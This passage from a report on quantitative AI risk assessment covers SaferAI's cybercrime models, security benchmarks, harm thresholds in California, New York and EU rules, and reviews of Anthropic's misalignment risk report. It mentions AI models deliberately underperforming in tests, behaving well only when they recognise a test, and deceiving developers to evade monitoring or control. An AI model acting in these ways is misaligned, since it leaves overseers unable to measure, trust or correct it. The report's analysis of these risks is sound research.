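The same commenter points out that more criminals will try an attack if AI makes it profitable, and that victims will spend more on defence if losses mount. In the invented example, if profits raise the number of attackers from 120 to 300, the yearly harm becomes $54 million. If the number stays at 120 and defenders halve the success rate to 3%, the harm is $10.8 million, barely more than without AI. SaferAI's models hold defences constant, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools faster than defenders. SaferAI accepts that this static approach is probably the biggest drawback of its models.

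Murray and colleagues also expect their method to underestimate risks from rare, enormous losses, and they recommend modelling these separately. Suppose 99 successful attacks in 100 cause $100,000 of damage each and the last one causes $90.1 million. The average is $1 million, but an expert who thinks of a typical attack would answer $100,000, and the estimated total would be a tenth of the true figure.

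The choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common in the past, which Murray and colleagues defend for a 12-month forecast. The model can't usefully estimate harm from a new kind of attack, because the baseline is zero and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero, and it leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of.

An AI may also perform worse in tests than it could, because the testers did a poor job or because it deliberately holds back. This would make the estimates too low in every scenario that relies on its test scores. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other factor once risk models include it.

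### Benchmarks that expire

SaferAI looked for benchmarks that AI models were still far from solving, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. One of the two it chose was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% in late 2025. By July 2026, seven months after SaferAI published its risk models, the best score was around 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as saturated.

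They chose a simulated company network instead, in which an AI has to complete 32 steps to take control.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models completed the same number of steps on average, but one finished three times as often, so the choice of score affects how dangerous a model looks. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate. With two successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In an earlier test, Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts instead of six. Results also improve with more computing power, so a score means little without a stated computing budget.

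Baseline data on attacks without AI will also become scarce as criminals adopt it in ways that outsiders can't see, according to Jackson and colleagues. Researchers could then measure AI's contribution only by recruiting people for trials with and without it.

### Harms without a common unit

The cybercrime models measure harm only in dollars. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues leave out psychological and physical harm, so an attack that delays operations at a hospital would count only as a financial loss.

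Saeri and colleagues wanted to compare very different harms, so their scale puts 1 million deaths and $100 billion at the same level, which implies $100,000 per death. At $10 million per death, the value in the earlier example of a machine guard, a million deaths would correspond to $10 trillion, so the financial limit is much easier to reach. With cybercrime costing $500 billion a year, a 4% rise would add $100 billion over the five years. The researchers acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. An expert thinking of money and one thinking of deaths could give very different probabilities even if they agreed about the risks.

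Murray and colleagues believe their method also suits harmful manipulation, because manipulation involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. But it is doubtful that the harm can be measured. Researchers can measure how far a chatbot shifts people's opinions, but a shift of one percentage point that decides a close election would not change the result of a landslide. Whether the shift is harmful also depends on whether the chatbot deceived people or gave them good reasons. SaferAI doesn't claim that the method works for effects that spread gradually through society, such as bias or job losses.

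Harm from bad medical advice can be counted in serious injuries, but the factors that determine the total are hard to measure. Suppose people ask an AI a billion medical questions a year and 1% of the answers are dangerously wrong. If 1% of the people who get such an answer follow it without asking a doctor, and one in 1,000 of those is seriously injured, the total is 100 injuries. If each of those three rates could be three times higher or lower, the total could be anywhere from about 4 to 2,700. A fair comparison would also subtract the injuries that good answers prevent, so the net effect could be a benefit. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th for severity but 8th among the risks that most concerned the experts. The severity scale may leave out something the experts care about, but the gap could also arise because they rated severity only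 in their own fields and named concerns across all fields.

### The comparison with early nuclear risk assessment

SaferAI answers many of these objections by saying that nuclear risk assessment also began with rough numbers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that until the 1960s, the case for reactor safety was that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach these barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were possible but very unlikely, which required probabilities.

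The first large study, WASH-1400, appeared in 1975. It traced how smaller failures could combine into a catastrophe, gave each a probability and calculated the total. One adviser had asked whether the team should attempt this before it knew how. Critics attacked the results, and the NRC partly rejected them in 1979. But WASH-1400 had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such events.

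This history supports publishing rough estimates, because stating the assumptions explicitly allowed critics to correct them. It doesn't support relying on the totals, and SaferAI doesn't ask anyone to. The useful result in 1975 was the list of weak points. SaferAI's models produce similar lists, such as the stages at which most attacks fail, but no later event has confirmed them yet. The comparison with nuclear power may also be selective, since it is easy to pick a precedent where the method succeeded.

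The comparison is weakest for identifying possible failures, which was the easiest part of the 1975 analysts' work. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI works in open-ended surroundings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. Criminals also look for ways around new safeguards, a problem engineers don't face when they reinforce a valve. A reactor design stays in use for decades, long enough for analysts to correct their estimates, while developers replace AI models within months. For loss of control, SaferAI itself accepts that the nuclear approach doesn't fit and is working on a more qualitative one.

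Estimates of harm from cybercrime can be checked sooner than estimates of meltdown risk. Meltdowns are so rare that a wrong estimate could go unnoticed for decades, but cyberattacks happen every day. If a model predicts ten times the damage and losses hardly change, researchers who measure losses consistently will know within a year or two that something is wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve every task in its second benchmark, BountyBench. Companies that track such attacks should be able to see a rise of that size, but it would be harder to prove that AI had caused it, because AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

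## Harm thresholds in AI laws and company policies

Legislators and AI companies have set thresholds for general-purpose AI without waiting for reliable estimates of its harm. Laws in California and New York define a category of harm by the number of victims or the amount of damage. Companies mostly define a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Neither kind of threshold limits how probable the harm may be.

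### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, contains the full definition of a catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, and the model must do one of the following:

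- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's threshold applies only to harm from a single incident. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 500 people one at a time, those deaths would not meet it. Neither would 10,000 ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each, $10 billion in total, unless a court treated them as one incident. SaferAI's ransomware model estimates yearly losses from many such attacks, so its results can't be compared with California's threshold.

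The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the definition doesn't say how probable a material risk must be. A 1 in 20 chance of killing 51 people would surely qualify, while a 1 in 10,000 chance might not. SB 53 doesn't forbid developers from taking either risk, but it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

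In its findings, the legislature mentions hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but doesn't explain why it chose the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. An earlier draft set them at 100 people and $1 billion, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. By September 2025, the Assembly was analysing a version that lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the same amount of damage. If the two figures represent equally bad outcomes, the final law implies $20 million per victim and the earlier draft $10 million. Saeri and colleagues' severity scale implies $100,000 per death. The legislators probably didn't intend to set such an exchange rate, but the comparison shows how inconsistent the figures are.

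From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers. The review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the computing threshold may change while the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion stay the same.

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for reporting incidents. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer must tell the state within 15 days. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports could eventually provide some of the data that risk estimates lack, but to calculate a rate, researchers would also need to know how much people used the models.

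New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up with the same figures.

| Text | People in one incident | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, earlier draft | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Replaced |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, December 2025 | 100 or more deaths | $1 billion | Replaced |
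| New York, amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | In force from January 2027 |

The third row is based on a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). When the governor signed that version, Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the state would rewrite it the following year, largely to match California's language. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York therefore chose its figures for consistency with California rather than from evidence about harm. Reinforcement learning researchers had similarly reused Ray and colleagues' limit of 25.

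The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, adds that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, since one that sets itself a lenient threshold and meets it commits no violation.

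### Acceptance criteria in the EU

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to limiting risk. Companies that follow it must define criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and apply them with a safety margin. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the margin should allow for the possibility that a model becomes more capable after its assessment, that testers missed some of its capabilities, or that users find ways around its safeguards.

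Under the Code, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. It may describe risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or in a matrix that combines probability and impact, such as an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact. It can also use numbers, combining a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

Whether a company states its limit and estimate in numbers or words affects whether anyone can check the margin between them. If a company accepts a 1% chance of a certain harm and estimates 0.4%, the true risk could be two and a half times the estimate without exceeding the limit. If its limit is "moderate" and its estimate is "low", outsiders can't tell how large an error would put the true risk over the limit. *Open Problems* finds that companies often leave out the margin.

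### Why companies use capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can guide an untrained person through a dangerous task that now takes a specialist. The company tests the model before release, and if the model has reached the threshold, the company adds the safeguards or holds it back.

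Koessler and colleagues compare capability thresholds with thresholds on computing power and on risk. Computing power is easy to measure and can be forecast before training, but it is a poor guide to risk, so they recommend using it only to pick out models that need a closer look. The EU's AI Act does this at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Risk is the ideal quantity to limit, but estimates of it are unreliable. Capability tracks risk better than computing power does, and testers can measure it more reliably than risk.

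Much of a model's risk depends on factors other than its capability, such as who can use it. Suppose that 20 groups a year would use a model to attempt a certain attack, and that its help adds 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success. If all of them can use the model, it adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack. If the company checks its users and keeps out 19 of the groups, the same model adds only 0.1 points. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to start checking users, but not to judge whether the checks are good enough.

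*Open Problems* describes how companies' 2025 policies used such thresholds. If a model reached one of Meta's thresholds, the company could decide not to release it or to stop developing it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, each successive threshold required further safety and security measures. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also begun to write safety cases for some risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Meta and OpenAI linked their thresholds to general scenarios of harm, but a scenario mainly shows that a harm is possible.

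Each company defines and applies its own thresholds, so outsiders struggle to compare them. In American aviation, by contrast, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures for every manufacturer. Capability tests also miss harms that don't depend on unusual ability, such as discrimination against women by a program that sorts job applications.

Companies usually assess each kind of risk separately, which can hide the total risk. If a company accepted a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in each of five independent areas, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 4.9%. *Open Problems* leaves open how companies should combine such risks and whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

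### The case for and against risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for a company to accept whatever estimate it gets, and they see other advantages too. A risk threshold is less likely than a capability threshold to restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also helps a company divide its safety spending sensibly between the risks from cyberattacks and weapons, though they concede that risk estimates would do this even without a limit. Finally, a risk threshold lets a company choose its own safeguards, so the rule doesn't lock in measures that may soon be outdated.

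Their main objection to risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, because companies know what their models can do and governments know more about potential attackers.

Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee every use and aren't responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already face this problem when they decide who is liable for a harm. They suggest that regulators focus on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held responsible. California's definition, adopted a year later, also covers single large events.

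Risk thresholds create an incentive to underestimate risk. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues propose splitting a scenario into steps and having a different person estimate each one, so that nobody controls the overall estimate. This would help against one biased assessor, but not against a bias that all the assessors share, because their errors would multiply.

It is also unclear where the limit should be. Most regulators in other industries seem to have copied each other, and many use a risk of death of one in a million per year for individuals. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the frequencies that regulators call acceptable range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so an AI regulator copying an existing limit would have to choose among values that differ by up to a factor of 100,000. Maritime regulators have used aviation companies' revenue as a measure of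 benefit to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in the revenue of the company whose model helped to make it.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should mainly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. An invented example shows the steps:

1. The company decides that its model may add at most $100 million a year to the damage from a type of cybercrime.
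2. Its risk model assumes 1,000 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year and do $1 million of damage per success.
3. With 10,000 attempts, the limit allows the success rate to rise by 1 percentage point.
4. The company sets the capability threshold at the lowest test score for which experts expect a larger rise.

If there are 3,000 attackers, a model just below the threshold could add almost $300 million. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems too loose if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capability were very beneficial. This flexibility is sensible while estimates are poor, but it also lets the company avoid its own limit. To give the limit some effect, they suggest that a model exceeding a risk threshold could trigger further tests or a notice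 to the board or regulator. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define risk thresholds.

By the time Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but they could base these on capabilities instead of risk estimates. Three companies had published capability thresholds, and no regulator used them. Since then, California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define how much harm counts as catastrophic and let developers specify which capabilities concern them, but nobody has to state how likely those capabilities are to cause that much harm. *Open Problems* reports that companies still mostly relied on capability thresholds in 2026.

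### How small additions accumulate

Many AI developers judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds over a chosen baseline. *Open Problems* lists several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

Suppose a crime causes $10 billion of damage a year without AI. Three companies follow the same rule, which allows a release if it adds at most $1 billion to the damage criminals can do with the models already available.

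| Release | Yearly damage afterwards | Added to existing models | Added to a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, first model | $10.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Company B, first model | $11.7 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Company A, second model | $12.6 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Company C, first model | $13.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
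| Company B, second model | $14.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Company A, third model | $15.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $5.3 billion |

The damage rises by more than half even though every release complies. *Open Problems* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The baseline also determines which releases pass. If Company A compared its second model with the situation just after its first, it would find an increase of $1.8 billion and have to hold the model back. Every release after the first would fail if measured against a world without AI.

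The calculation is even more lenient when companies offer equally capable models. If criminals need only one of two such models, withdrawing the other doesn't reduce the harm. Each company can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even if the two models together add $5 billion. Armstrong and Levinstein's two laser-aiming AIs had the same problem. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

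It is reasonable to consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds, because a company that holds back a model no more dangerous than those already available gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. But it is a mistake to use marginal risk as the only limit. European transport regulators apply a stricter comparison that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing ones. Because that rule allows no increase in risk, repeated approvals can't gradually lower the standard, although more traffic can still cause more accidents.

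A regulator could also set a fixed budget for the total damage that all models together add to what would occur without AI. If that budget were $3 billion, Company C's release would exceed it. But Company C would add no more damage than its competitors did, and would fail only because they released their models first. The regulator would have to decide how to divide the budget among companies. It would also need to estimate how much crime would occur without AI, which becomes harder as more criminals use AI.

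### Anthropic's argument that its risk is low

Anthropic's reports on its own models are an example of a developer arguing that a risk is acceptable. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models up to July 15. In one part, Anthropic concluded that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues had called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025).

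The argument rests on eight claims. Six of them concern how likely or harmful different kinds of misalignment are, and whether safeguards would work.

| Subject | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Models have strong hidden abilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment across all situations | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations | Low |
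| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment in particular situations | Likely |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment across all situations | Somewhat likely |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the important threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

To compare such an assessment with a limit, a reader has to turn the words into numbers. Someone might take "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The probability that unknown misalignment across all situations exists and gets past the safeguards would then be 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. Someone who chose 5% and 50% would get 2.5%, about three times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and California's law sets no maximum probability to compare the results with.

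Anthropic supports its conclusion of "very unlikely" with four weaker findings. Two are that severe misalignment is "unlikely", one based on experience with earlier models and the other on an assessment of the current ones. The other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely", one based on experiments with training designed to cause problems and the other on a review of how Anthropic trained the current models. Together, such findings can justify a stronger conclusion only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could undermine several of these findings at once. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

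*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examined this argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

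The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be safe, so a company that releases models every few months can't rely on that argument for long. Evidence that the company's training reliably produces well-behaved models would be more likely to apply to later models.

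METR also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that AI could automate AI research and speed up the development of more dangerous models. Anthropic called this risk very low in its February 2026 report, but METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

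These two findings are compatible, since a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Companies prefer capability thresholds because capability is easier to measure than risk, but here even a reviewer with access to internal data couldn't rule out that the models had crossed one.

Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. California allows such changes if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A company may have good reasons to change a threshold, such as when an old test no longer distinguishes between models. But a threshold set in advance protects against self-serving reasoning only if the company can't easily move it when a model approaches it. A developer could assess each new model against both the old and new thresholds and publish both results.
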